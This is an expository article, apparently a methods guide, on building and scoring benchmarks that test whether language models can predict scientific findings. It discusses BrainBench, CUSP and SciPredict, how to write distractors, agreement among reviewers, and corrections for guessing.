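At the first changed word, the model had seen only the text before it, so it couldn't have relied on a clash with a later sentence. It was already right on 71% of items at that point, compared with 83% after the full text. Predicting that one word therefore accounted for about two thirds of its lead over chance. This is good evidence that the models weren't mainly detecting inconsistencies left by careless editing. It doesn't show that the prediction drew on neuroscience, since the original word may just be more common in abstracts of that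 type.

The other two controls test for memorisation. If a model had been trained on the original abstract, it would give the original a lower perplexity for that reason alone. Luo and colleagues used a standard check that compares a text's perplexity with how much it can be shrunk by zlib, a file-compression program that has no training data. If zlib compresses a passage poorly but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any large training set, showed this pattern, but BrainBench's abstracts did not.

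However, the check can't detect a paper that a model has read only once, so it rules out little besides heavy repetition. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew which scientific papers were in the training data, and those papers scored about the same on this measure as papers that weren't. They suggest that a model stores a paper it has read once as part of a general pattern, not word for word.

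The models' training cutoffs are more reassuring, since Galactica's data ended in July 2022, Llama 2's in September and Falcon's in December, all before the journal published the abstracts. Mistral's cutoff is unknown. Preprints could still have been online earlier, which would tend to make abstracts from early 2023 easier than those from late 2023. For the three largest models, Luo and colleagues found correlations between publication date and difficulty of 0.003, −0.032 and 0.033, all indistinguishable from zero. Publication date is only a rough guide to whether a preprint existed, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

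### Could the edited copy just read worse?

None of these checks addresses the most awkward possibility, which is that the editing itself could make the altered abstract less predictable, for reasons unrelated to the science. Somebody wrote the real abstract as a whole, and then a person trying to change as little as possible replaced some of its words. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, so it would also reflect any effect of that editing.

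The three real items that Luo and colleagues plotted word by word are weak evidence of this. In two of them, nearly all the changes are plain reversals, such as "lower" and "higher", and the perplexity gap stayed below about 0.15. In the third, the changes include "palatability" versus "diversity" and "chemogenetic" versus "electrophysiological", and the gap reached about half a point. Three items are too few to prove anything, but replacing a technical word plausibly disturbs the text more than reversing a direction does.

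Wording alone may shift perplexity by as much as BrainBench's edits do. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports that replacing words in abstracts with synonyms shifted perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, and concludes that perplexity reflects scientific meaning. That shift is small if the aim is to tell surprising papers from unsurprising ones, but BrainBench needs a much finer measurement. The effect size that Luo and colleagues report for Mistral implies a standard deviation of about 2 points across BrainBench's original abstracts, so half a standard deviation is about 1 point, which is more than the gap in any of the three plotted items. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different abstracts and models.

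The original can also have an advantage that better editing wouldn't remove. BrainBench keeps the original background and methods, which can contain clues to the result because researchers wrote them after seeing it. The lamp abstract opens by saying that bright light might help. If the lamps had made the nurses worse, the team would probably have opened with a warning about light at night. A model trained on millions of abstracts may have learned which openings lead to which endings. The pattern is real, but it wouldn't help a laboratory that has planned an experiment and has no abstract yet.

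None of the four controls separates the effect of editing from the effect of the finding, but one more could. For each abstract, the editor would make another copy that changes the same number of words but keeps the result, for example by turning "fewer errors" into "a lower error count". If the models also picked the original over these reworded copies about 80% of the time, the BrainBench score would mostly reflect the editing. If they picked it about half the time, that explanation would be ruled out.

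### Small models and reversed text

Two follow-ups from the same group bear on what the models had learned. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) asked whether a model needs broad training and reasoning ability to do well on BrainBench. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, a design OpenAI published in 2019, and trained it from scratch on only neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. This version is about a fiftieth of the size of the smallest model in the main comparison.

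It scored 63%, about the same as the experts. Larger versions did better, as did some other small models that the group tried:

| Test-taker | Accuracy on BrainBench |
|---|---|
| 171 experts | 63.4% |
| Experts, top fifth by self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, neuroscience text only | 63% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, neuroscience text only | 72% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 70.5% |
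| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 82.5% |
| Average of the fifteen models in the main comparison | 81.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 83% |
| The same Mistral model after extra training on neuroscience | 86% |

With 200 items, each model's score has a margin of error of around 5 to 7 points, so the smallest GPT-2 and the experts are tied. Luo, Sun and Love also found that training on neuroscience worked better when they replaced GPT-2's usual tokens with a set made from neuroscience papers. The usual tokens come from general web text and break up many technical terms, while the new set kept the names of brain regions and neurotransmitters whole.

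These small models are a better test of memorization than the compression check, because the group chose every document in the training data and left out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. There is no such control for Phi-3, which Microsoft released in April 2024, after all the abstracts had appeared.

Luo, Sun and Love conclude that statistical patterns in a field's literature can be enough for expert-level prediction, and suggest that many discoveries may be variations on noisy signals already present in decades of papers. A sceptic would interpret the same 63% differently. The smallest GPT-2 can't hold a sensible conversation about an experiment, so if it ties with neuroscientists, the task may be a poor test of understanding experiments. The experts' score may also be low because they haven't practised spotting edited abstracts.

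The sceptic's argument is stronger, at least for the weakest models. Luo, Sun and Love may be right that the patterns are about neuroscience, but a tie on this task can't show it, because patterns in how researchers write would produce the same tie. Results from the larger models are harder to dismiss. The average score of the fifteen models is 18 points higher than the smallest GPT-2's, and it would be odd if sensitivity to clumsy wording explained the whole difference.

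In the other follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with the text reversed letter by letter, then tested them on reversed BrainBench items. The reversed-text models did as well as models trained on normal text, and the largest beat the experts. The researchers concluded that, because people could not learn from reversed text, a model's success on a language task is poor evidence that it processes language as people do. They also reported that item difficulty for the reversed-text models correlated less with item difficulty for people (0.05, against 0.13 for the models trained on normal text).

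*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did not reproduce that last finding after correcting mistakes in the earlier experiment, which had the same lead author. The earlier experiment had left out the special token that marks the start of a text and had used different tokens for forward and reversed text, so the two kinds of model were not scoring the same sequences. In the 27 models trained with these mistakes corrected, forward and backward models again had similar BrainBench scores, but now their agreement with people was also similarly slight (0.12 and 0.10).

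The 2025 paper also proves why the scores should be similar. The probability of a text doesn't depend on the order in which one works it out. For two words:

> p(fewer) × p(errors | fewer) = p(errors) × p(fewer | errors)

Both sides are the probability of the phrase "fewer errors". The same holds for a whole abstract, so a perfect forward model and a perfect backward model would give every abstract the same perplexity and make the same choice on every question. Real models only come close to this. But forward and backward models would match whether they were responding to the science or to the style, so the reversed-text experiments can't help decide between the two.

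### Pairing two real ideas

A builder can avoid the problem of edited text by making both options real, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues do in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each item describes two methods that researchers have tested for the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and the question is which performed better. The correct answer is the method that won on more of the benchmarks in the source paper.

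Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract the ideas and results from conference papers, and to summarise each idea without its results. They took both ideas in a pair from the same paper's results, so that differences in experimental set-up wouldn't determine which did better, and dropped ties. Students with experience of reading AI papers then checked the test items against the original papers. In the first round of cross-checking, 11% of the sampled items had the wrong answer, and by the fourth round 2.5% did. The most common error was about whether a higher or lower score was better, since a high attack success rate, for example, is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences.

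The finished test had 1,585 pairs of ideas, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. That model got 51.9%, even with a tool that searched older papers for relevant evidence. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it got 77%. Wen and colleagues call the untrained models no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh, because random guessing would score only 25% on this test. They asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right.

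They also point out that BrainBench is much easier, since even a small model with some extra training scores above 80% on it. No model without extra training did as well here as such models had done at spotting altered abstracts. But the topics, the models and the way of asking also changed, so we can't attribute the drop to the absence of edited text alone.

For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Taking only the best performer on each topic raised the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%), though choosing the best performers after seeing their results inflates that score. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is suggestive,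 but its lead over the best performers is only two pairs.

Real pairs also allow shortcuts. Researchers usually publish a new method because it beats the older ones, so a test-taker could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues split the test items by whether the newer idea had won, and the system's accuracy changed little. The system slightly favored longer descriptions. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not lead the system to choose it.

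They then had a language model look at small batches of pairs and propose features that might separate the ideas the system favoured from those it didn't. The model made 500 suggestions, of which 289 were usable. On average the system scored 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. For 34 features, including how complex or how specialised an idea was, the second figure fell below 62%. So the system relies on such features, or on something correlated with them, but it still scores well above 50% when they point to the loser, as one would hope. Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out other shortcuts.

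The last test by Wen and colleagues used unpublished ideas from an earlier project. That project had collected new ideas for prompting language models, about half from researchers and half from an AI system, and had paid experts to carry them out. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the standard method it was meant to improve on. No model could have read the results, because they were unpublished. But they took the descriptions from unpublished papers reporting the finished experiments, so knowledge of the results could still have influenced the wording. The system got 21 of the 33 pairs right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

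These figures are also dated, since they describe GPT-4.1 and other models of its time, and newer models may have been trained on the papers behind the main test. The unpublished pairs are the part most worth repeating, but each idea took an average of 103 hours to carry out. Using 330 pairs instead of 33 would shrink the margin of error from about 16 points to 5 and would take roughly 34,000 hours of experts' work.

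## Writing several wrong conclusions and checking them

Pairing two real ideas, as Wen and colleagues did, works only where a paper has compared two things. For most findings, a builder who wants three or four options has to write the others. The original lamp item went wrong here, because its key shared a half with every distractor. Here is a version about sleep that avoids the problem:

> Researchers randomly assigned 180 night-shift nurses to sit beside either a bright lamp or a dim one during the last hour of each shift for six weeks. Wrist sensors recorded how long each nurse took to fall asleep at home and how many hours the nurse then slept. How did the bright-lamp group compare, on average, with the dim-lamp group?
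>
> A. It took longer to fall asleep and slept for about as many hours.
> B. It took longer to fall asleep and slept for fewer hours.
> C. It fell asleep sooner and slept for about as many hours.
> D. It fell asleep sooner and slept for fewer hours.

The key is A. Every half-answer appears exactly twice, so counting phrases no longer helps.

### What a distractor has to do

A distractor has to be false given what the study found. Here, the averages of 38 and 27 minutes and the equal hours of sleep together rule out B, C and D.

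A wrong conclusion also has to be plausible to someone who knows the field. Option D is the weak one because people who fall asleep sooner don't usually sleep less, so a sleep researcher might discard it at once. If every four-option question has one wrong answer that a test-taker can rule out, guessing scores 33% on average instead of 25%, and a model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 60% instead of 55%.

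A distractor should answer the same question as the key. "It made fewer errors at work" is true of the imaginary study but has nothing to do with sleep. Some test-takers would reject it as off topic and others would choose it because it's true, and the builder would learn little from either choice.

Finally, a wrong conclusion should match the key in length, detail and hedging. Builders tend to write the key more carefully than the other options, because they may have to defend it. If A read "It took about 11 minutes longer to fall asleep, although total sleep appeared similar", the extra detail and the cautious "appeared" would mark it as the one from a real paper.

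It is hard to write a wrong conclusion that is both plausible and false, because the most tempting one is usually one that could easily have been true. Sometimes it is true, in another study or in a part of the same study that the builder didn't read.

### Five sources of wrong answers

| Source | A wrong answer for the lamp study | How this source tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The real result, reversed | The bright-lamp group fell asleep sooner. | General knowledge rules it out. |
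| The effect moved to another variable | The bright-lamp group fell asleep as quickly but slept for fewer hours. | The study found that effect too, or never measured it. |
| A rival hypothesis from the paper's introduction | Daylight on the way home cancelled out the effect of the lamps. | The researchers mentioned the idea but didn't test it. |
| A common misconception | Bright light tired the nurses' eyes, so they fell asleep sooner. | No specialist believes it. |
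| Free writing by a language model | The bright-lamp group's bedtimes varied more from day to day. | It sounds reasonable, and nobody knows whether it's false. |

Reversals and moved effects are the easiest to check, because the results section usually contains the number that shows they are false. Rival hypotheses make more interesting questions because the researchers took them seriously, but the introduction may also reveal which hypothesis they expect to be wrong. Misconceptions are good distractors in a school exam because pupils hold them. In a test for specialists, the nearest equivalent is an idea that the field used to favour, but a well-read test-taker will know that it no longer does.

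Language models are the cheapest source by far. They can also produce any of the other types if the instructions are tight enough.

### Reversing the result and denying it

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used strict instructions in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They studied field experiments in economics, in which researchers change something in people's ordinary lives, such as whether they receive a housing voucher, and measure the effect. A keyword search of leading journals from 2000 to 2024 produced 6,544 papers. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, screened them for real field experiments, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and a manual check left 276.

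Claude then filled in a form for each paper. Six fields (the aim, treatments, outcomes, participants, duration and procedure) became the stem. A seventh held the conclusions, which Claude split into single statements in a separate session. For each statement, it wrote two distractors. For the real conclusion that "receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates", Claude changed "reduces" to "increases" in one distractor and wrote in the other that there was no relationship between vouchers and employment rates. Models from OpenAI chose among the three options in shuffled order, 20 times per conclusion.

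GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best. It scored 75% when it answered straight away and 78% when it first had to name the considerations that would decide the answer, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The manual checks show the risk of automating this work. Chen and colleagues compared the extracted conclusions with the papers, threw out 377 as incomprehensible or absent from the source, and kept 1,261. Nearly a quarter of the keys were therefore unusable before anyone considered the distractors. The researchers also removed exact figures from 86 of the remaining conclusions, turning "increases income by 30%" into "increases income". They did this to test direction rather than size, but it also keeps the figure from revealing which answer is the key.

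Null results are hard to handle with this method. If job training had no effect on income, there is no direction to reverse, and "no relationship" is the correct answer instead of a distractor. Chen and colleagues found no problems when they checked the distractors by hand, which may mean that few of their conclusions were null results. In that case "no relationship" is hardly ever correct, and a test-taker who notices this can ignore it, which puts the chance level closer to 50% than to 33%. They don't report how often each type of answer was correct, so readers can't compare the 78% with the score for always choosing the most common type.

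The average also hides how consistent GPT-4o's answers were. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, with only about a tenth in between. Most of its mistakes were therefore on conclusions it nearly always got wrong, and asking more often doesn't help with those. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy barely changed between 10, 20 and 30 repeats.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is weak. They had Claude label the topic and tone of each conclusion and tested whether the labels predicted accuracy. For GPT-4o, the labels explained about 4% of the variation when the model answered straight away and 2% when it reasoned first, and the 2% was not significantly different from zero. Some of the 18% may be experiments with surprising results, and others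 may be faulty items. Someone would have to read them to find out. For anyone building a benchmark, a similar set of consistent failures is a good place to start looking for wrong answer keys.

The pipeline was most accurate on papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff, and the researchers take this as a sign that the score did not depend on memory. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because economists often circulate working papers years before a journal publishes them, so GPT-4o may have seen the findings in training.

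### How a model wrote CUSP's questions

CUSP gives the writing model far more freedom. Wu and colleagues started from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. About three-quarters are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest are prominent AI papers and records on AI benchmarks. A screening step kept only abstracts with a concrete, verifiable result. For example, it rejected a paper on elephant whiskers because the abstract reported no measurable quantity.

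A language model then split each abstract into three parts: the problem, the technical approach and the results. It had instructions to leave out new names and acronyms and describe what the thing does, because an unfamiliar name among the options would reveal the new discovery. The rule also covered well-known names, so the model had to describe the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 as an enzyme that RNA guides to its target.

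GPT-4o used these parts to write a question of the form "given this problem, which approach is most likely to achieve this result by this date?" The correct answer was the paper's approach, and GPT-4o wrote three rival approaches as wrong answers. All four options had to be short and alike in length, structure and tone. The wrong answers could not be opposites, obvious negatives or approaches that sounded less effective than the real one.

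Those instructions deal well with matching and plausibility. But GPT-4o also had to make sure that each wrong approach would solve the same problem and "theoretically achieve the exact same result". Such an approach differs from what one team did, but that doesn't make it a false answer to a question about what is likely to achieve the result.

A second model, Grok-3 from xAI, compared each draft with the abstract, checking the stem, the key and the distractors separately. It removed 638 of the 4,766 multiple-choice drafts, leaving 4,128. In one rejected draft, GPT-4o had added a 30% cut in computing costs that the abstract didn't mention. A human reviewer had approved that draft.

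To test Grok-3's checking, Wu and colleagues had ten people, mostly graduate-level researchers, apply the same criteria to questions from 200 events. The reviewers agreed with 85.8% of Grok-3's decisions to keep a multiple-choice item. If that sample is typical, they would have removed about one in seven items from the finished set, or nearly 600. Their expertise was in AI, materials science and chemistry, whereas CUSP's largest field is biology. Both the reviewers and Grok-3 judged the items against the abstracts, so they had little chance of noticing that another laboratory had made the approach in a distractor work.

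### Why GPT-5.4 missed the opioid question

One published CUSP item concerns the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain. The same drugs can dangerously slow breathing. The question asks which approach is most likely to strengthen pain relief, without increasing the effects on breathing and the heart, by December 2025. In plainer words, the options are:

- A. drugs that favour receptor states in which GTP, a molecule involved in the receptor's signalling, is released more readily than it binds;
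- B. drugs that hold the receptor in shapes that pass on a weaker signal;
- C. drugs that steer the receptor towards a pathway involving the protein beta-arrestin, and away from its usual partners, the G proteins;
- D. drugs that make cells draw the receptor inside, which cuts the signal short.

The key is A, and GPT-5.4 chose B. In its explanation, it first eliminated one option because evidence up to 2025 suggested that beta-arrestin was not a reliable route to safer opioids, and another because drawing the receptor into the cell had not consistently separated pain relief from slowed breathing. It then rated drugs that only partly activate the receptor as the most plausible of the remaining options.

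B is a reasonable answer to the question as written. CUSP's other questions about the same paper show that the actual finding was narrower. The researchers gave mice a drug that favours GTP release, at doses that barely worked alone, together with morphine or fentanyl. Pain relief became stronger and lasted longer, and fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart did not increase. The multiple-choice stem leaves out the combination with a second drug, so it reads like a question about designing a safer opioid to take alone. B is a serious candidate for that, and nothing in the finding shows that it would fail.

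Small changes to the stem could also have changed the outcome. CUSP's free-response question on this paper opens with the fact that the exchange of GTP and a related molecule runs in both directions. The multiple-choice stem omits this strong hint towards A. With it, GPT-5.4 might have got the item right without knowing any more pharmacology.

GPT-5.4 was judging which approach would work best, but the answer key records which approach a particular laboratory published. The two are often the same, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered 79% of the CUSP multiple-choice items published after its cutoff. When they differ, a wrong answer isn't good evidence of poor scientific judgement.

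A builder can fix the opioid item by asking about the outcome. The stem would describe the mice, the two drugs and the doses, and the options would combine stronger or unchanged pain relief with slower or unchanged breathing. The measurements would then show whether each of the four options is right or wrong. However, Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can predict which approach researchers will take, and the revised item would no longer test that.

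### Distractors that are also true

CUSP's example about AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind to, has a different fault. The key describes a "diffusion-based" design, which starts from a noisy structure and refines it step by step. One distractor describes a design based on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, but AlphaFold 3 uses transformers too. Elsewhere in their paper, Wu and colleagues list attention mechanisms and transformers among the advances that made AlphaFold possible. Because the two options describe parts of the same system, a test-taker who knows its design well has more reason to hesitate than one who has only read the headline.

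Grok-3 was instructed to reject distractors that the abstract directly supported. This check catches a distractor that restates the paper's own claim, but it misses one that is true according to the paper's methods section or another paper. It also misses one that the study never tested, such as the suggestion that the nurses' bedtimes became more variable. A checker therefore needs three verdicts (true, false and untested), because a checker who could only answer "supported" or "not supported" would group the untested options with the false ones.

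A second defensible answer, like an ambiguous stem, lowers the highest score a knowledgeable test-taker can expect. A model that has learned which kind of approach gets into *Nature* could do better on questions with two defensible answers without understanding either one.

Expert review helps less than one might hope, because experts disagree about which items are sound. For PubHealthBench, a set of questions about UK government public-health guidance, two experts judged whether items were valid, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.39. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two people would reach by chance:

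> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two reviewers each approve 90% of items, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.39 means they agree on about 89%. Nearly all of that agreement is on items they both approve. They both reject fewer than a third of the items that at least one of them rejects. So if only one reviewer checks the items, the list of bad items depends heavily on who that reviewer is.

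### Rules borrowed from exam writers

Teachers have written multiple-choice questions for much longer than AI researchers have, and they have rules for it. In BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues use 19 rules from a study of nursing exams. Some concern the stem, which should state a clear problem and avoid negatives such as "except". Several would improve any set of distractors:

- Exactly one option is the best answer.
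- Every distractor is plausible and relevant.
- All options have similar length, detail and grammar.
- The key doesn't repeat distinctive words from the stem.
- The key doesn't combine elements that keep recurring in the distractors.

The original lamp item broke the last of these rules, a flaw that exam writers call a convergence cue. Another rule forbids vague words such as "often" and "usually". Unless the stem asks only what the study measured, this rule needs care with scientific conclusions, because a hedge may be part of the finding.

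BenchMarker has language models judge each item against each rule. The best single model agreed with human labels on 82% of judgements about AI benchmarks, but a model that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed on 74%. It is therefore better to read a flagged item before deciding whether to delete it. Balepur and colleagues also advise against relying on the tool without human review.

They ran it on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, mostly about common sense, school science and mathematics. None of the benchmarks was built from published findings. In seven of the 12, the tool flagged over 90% of items for breaking at least two rules, the level the nursing study had treated as unacceptable. Benchmarks that reused real student exams had far fewer faults than those written by online workers or by models.

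Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. Some faults, such as an implausible distractor, should make an item easier, so if faults cause the gap, the ones that confuse test-takers must be more common or lower scores more. But the faults may not cause the gap, since difficult material is also harder to write about clearly.

Dropping the faulty items changed the ranking of the ten models slightly more than dropping the same number at random. GPT-5 fell from first to second, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. Gemini's rise should be treated with some caution because it was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules, so the cleaned set may favour items it rated as clear. The result still matters when comparing models that are a point or two apart.

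### When a model repairs the options

BenchMarker also covers revised benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which adds model-written distractors to MMLU, an older set of four-option exam questions. The questions got harder, with average accuracy falling from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the test-taker has to give the change in atomic number of an element that emits particles. The key is "zero", but one of the model-written distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing.

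Balepur and colleagues present this as a repair that added new faults, which it was. It doesn't follow that models write worse distractors than exam writers do. MMLU items have three distractors and most MMLU-Pro items have about nine. If 10% of items with three distractors contain one that is also correct, then tripling the number at the same quality would give:

> 1 − (1 − 0.10)³ ≈ 27%

The same calculation for implausible distractors gives about 20%. In both cases, the tool found slightly less than the calculated rate. These estimates are rough, because faults may cluster in certain items and MMLU-Pro also changed the mix of questions. But most of the increase could be due to having more distractors, since each is another chance to make a mistake.

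Asking a model to correct known faults didn't work well either. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, and gave them the faults that the tool had found in each question. Before the rewrite, 97% of the questions broke at least two rules. Afterwards, 64% to 68% still did, and more than half of the rewritten questions had a fault that the original lacked.

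Using several models may not solve this. Research from 2026 found that different models write distractors that resemble one another's and differ from those that people write. CUSP's builders chose Grok-3 as the checker because GPT-4o had written the questions, and using another company's model is better than having GPT-4o check its own questions. But if the two models favor similar wrong answers, they may also miss the same faults. A person who knows the field is more likely to think of a wrong answer that neither model would write, such as the explanation that everyone in the laboratory believed before they saw the data.

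### A checking procedure

The following checks require one person with the full paper, one specialist who hasn't read it, and a second reader for a sample of the items.

1. Beside each distractor, write down the number or sentence in the results that makes it false. Replace any distractor that has none. For a question about which approach worked, this means finding evidence that the other approaches did not, and the source paper will seldom contain it.
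2. Give the paper, the stem and the shuffled options to someone who doesn't know the key. Have that person mark every option as true, false or untested instead of choosing one. Keep the item only if exactly one option is true and all the others are false.
3. Give the stem and options, without the paper, to the specialist, and ask which options are too silly to consider. Replace those, but keep items that the specialist merely gets wrong.
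4. Put the options in a column and compare their length, figures, hedges and repeated phrases.
5. Have the second reader repeat the true, false or untested marking on a random sample of at least 100 items. Publish the kappa and the number of items rejected.
6. After changing any option, run all the checks on that item again.

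## How guessing, elimination and answer format change the score

A test-taker who doesn't know what a study found can still pick the key by luck. The chance of doing so depends on how many options are *live*, meaning that the test-taker can't rule them out. For example, the four options in the lamp item about sleep combine falling asleep sooner or later with sleeping for as many hours or for fewer. Someone who knows only that bright light keeps people awake can rule out C and D, which leaves two live options and a 50% chance of guessing the key.

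A simple model assumes that a test-taker knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and picks at random among *m* live options on all the others. One in *m* of those guesses comes out right, so:

> accuracy = k + (1 − k) / m

A test-taker who knows half the answers scores 62.5% with four live options, 66.7% with three and 75% with two.

Suppose two models each know 30% of the answers on their own four-option test and guess the rest. On one test, every item has one distractor that is easy to rule out, which leaves three options to guess from. On the other, every item has two such distractors, which leaves two options. The models would score 53.3% and 65%, a gap of nearly 12 points caused entirely by the distractors.

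Elimination can also reflect real knowledge, as it does for the person who drops C and D. The trouble is that partial knowledge sometimes earns full credit. One of SciPredict's published items compares white-faced and brown capuchin monkeys on social tolerance (how readily they feed close together) and on solving puzzles for food. In simplified form, the options are:

- A. The two species are equal on both.
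- B. White-faced capuchins are higher on both.
- C. White-faced capuchins are lower on both.
- D. White-faced capuchins are more tolerant but worse at the puzzles.

The correct answer, C, is the only option in which white-faced capuchins are the less tolerant species. A test-taker who already knows they are less tolerant can choose it without predicting anything about puzzles. The item's background notes even mention the "notable social tolerance" of the group that brown capuchins belong to.

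### Correcting a score for guessing

Turning the formula round gives an estimate of *k* from a score:

> k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Correcting for guessing on a four-option test means subtracting 25 points and dividing by 0.75, so 62.5% becomes 50%. The correction makes the biggest difference on two-option tests. On BrainBench, which has two options per question, the averages of 81.4% for models and 63.4% for experts become 63% and 27%, doubling the models' lead from 18 points to 36.

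The correction for guessing assumes that the test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea, finds all the remaining options equally tempting, and answers every item. It also assumes that nobody holds a false belief, which fails badly for language models. In the test built from economics field experiments, GPT-4o scored 78% with three options. By the formula, it knew 67% of the answers and guessed the other 33%, so its choices on about a third of the conclusions should have varied over the 20 repeats. They varied on only about a tenth, because most of its errors were consistent mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

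The estimate also depends on the number of live options, which nobody observes directly. Here is the formula applied to the multiple-choice scores that Wu and colleagues report for CUSP, on events after each model's knowledge cutoff:

| Model | Accuracy | k with four live options | k with three | k with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 72% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 60% | 55% | 40% |
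| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 37% | 30% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 43.4% | 25% | 15% | below zero |

GPT-5.4's estimate is fairly reliable because it had less to guess. For GPT-4o, the estimate could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Llama 3.3 can't have narrowed every item to two options, since guessing between them would have scored at least 50%. The number of options left on an item may also differ between models, because a model that knows more can usually rule out more.

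Guessing matters most where scores are low, as they are on SciPredict. The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested got between 14% and 26% of its tasks right. About 40% of those tasks are multiple choice. A test-taker who guessed blindly at every multiple-choice task and failed everything else would average 10% overall if those tasks all had four options (0.4 × 25%) and 13.3% if they all had three, which is just below the weakest model's 14%.

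If a model can answer the same share *k* of every kind of task without guessing, its overall score with four options is 0.1 + 0.9*k*. A score of 14% then means *k* is about 4%, and a score of 26% means it is about 18%. With three options, *k* is about 1% and 15%. The human specialists scored about 20%, which would mean they knew roughly 8% to 11% of the answers. These estimates are rough because numerical tasks were harder for the models than multiple choice, so *k* can't have been the same for both. But luck could account for a large part of every score on this benchmark, including the specialists'.

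SciPredict's appendix allows an item to have several correct options, but the paper's accuracy formula assumes one, so the score expected from blind guessing is uncertain. If a test-taker had to name every correct option and no others, there would be 15 possible answers to a four-option item, and a blind guess would succeed 7% of the time. If two options were correct and either earned the point, guessing one option would succeed half the time. Builders who allow several correct options should report how many items have them and how they scored those items.

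### How many options to write

Adding answer options reduces the effect of guessing on the score, but the benefit of each extra option shrinks quickly. The table below is for a test-taker who knows half the answers. Its last column shows the number of items needed to estimate *k* with a margin of error of 5 points.

| Live options | Accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1,150 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 770 |
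| 4 | 62.5% | 640 |
| 5 | 60% | 580 |
| 10 | 55% | 470 |
| No lucky guesses | 50% | 380 |

Going from two options to three saves about 380 items, while going from four to ten saves only about 170 and requires six more distractors per item. The builder would have to write about 1,900 distractors for the four-option test and 4,200 for the ten-option test.

Michael Rodriguez pooled 80 years of exam research in 2005 and concluded that three options are best for most exams, partly because people can answer more three-option questions in the same time, so the exam can cover more of the subject. That reason also applies to a human baseline, since a busy specialist may answer only a handful of questions. It hardly applies to a model, which can read ten options almost as easily as three. Writing a third distractor also makes sense when a benchmark builder has few suitable papers and needs to get more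 out of each one.

Question writers seldom manage more than two distractors that anyone chooses. Suppose a ten-option item has seven distractors that no informed test-taker would consider. That leaves three plausible options, so someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 66.7%, instead of the 55% expected if all ten were plausible. A reader who applied the ten-option correction to that score would conclude that the test-taker knew 63%. MMLU-Pro's ten options seem to have this problem. A small model that saw only the options got 41% right, which is what blind guessing among two or three options would produce.

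A builder can count how often test-takers choose each distractor. One that almost nobody picks isn't reducing lucky guesses. For most benchmarks of this kind, three or four options that have passed the checks are a better use of effort than ten that haven't.

### Letting the test-taker decline

Another way to limit guessing is to let the model decline to answer. LAB-Bench, the 2024 collection that included LitQA2, added an option to its questions for when there isn't enough information to answer. Evaluators can then report accuracy over all questions, the share the model attempted, and accuracy over the attempted ones.

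Overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions can rank models in opposite orders. Say two models each know the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. One guesses at the other 60, gets 15 of them right and scores 55%. The other declines all 60 and scores 40%, although every answer it gave was correct. The guesser is 15 points ahead on overall accuracy and 45 points behind on attempted questions, even though both models know the same number of answers.

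*Negative marking* removes the reward for blind guessing. On a four-option test, a wrong answer loses a third of a point and a declined question scores zero. Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 answers. If it guesses blindly on the other 60, it can expect 15 correct guesses and 45 wrong ones, for a score of 55 − 45/3 = 40, the same as if it had declined them. Guessing still raises the expected score when the model can rule out a wrong option. If it can rule out one on each of the 60 questions, it can expect 20 correct guesses and 40 wrong ones, for a score of about 47.

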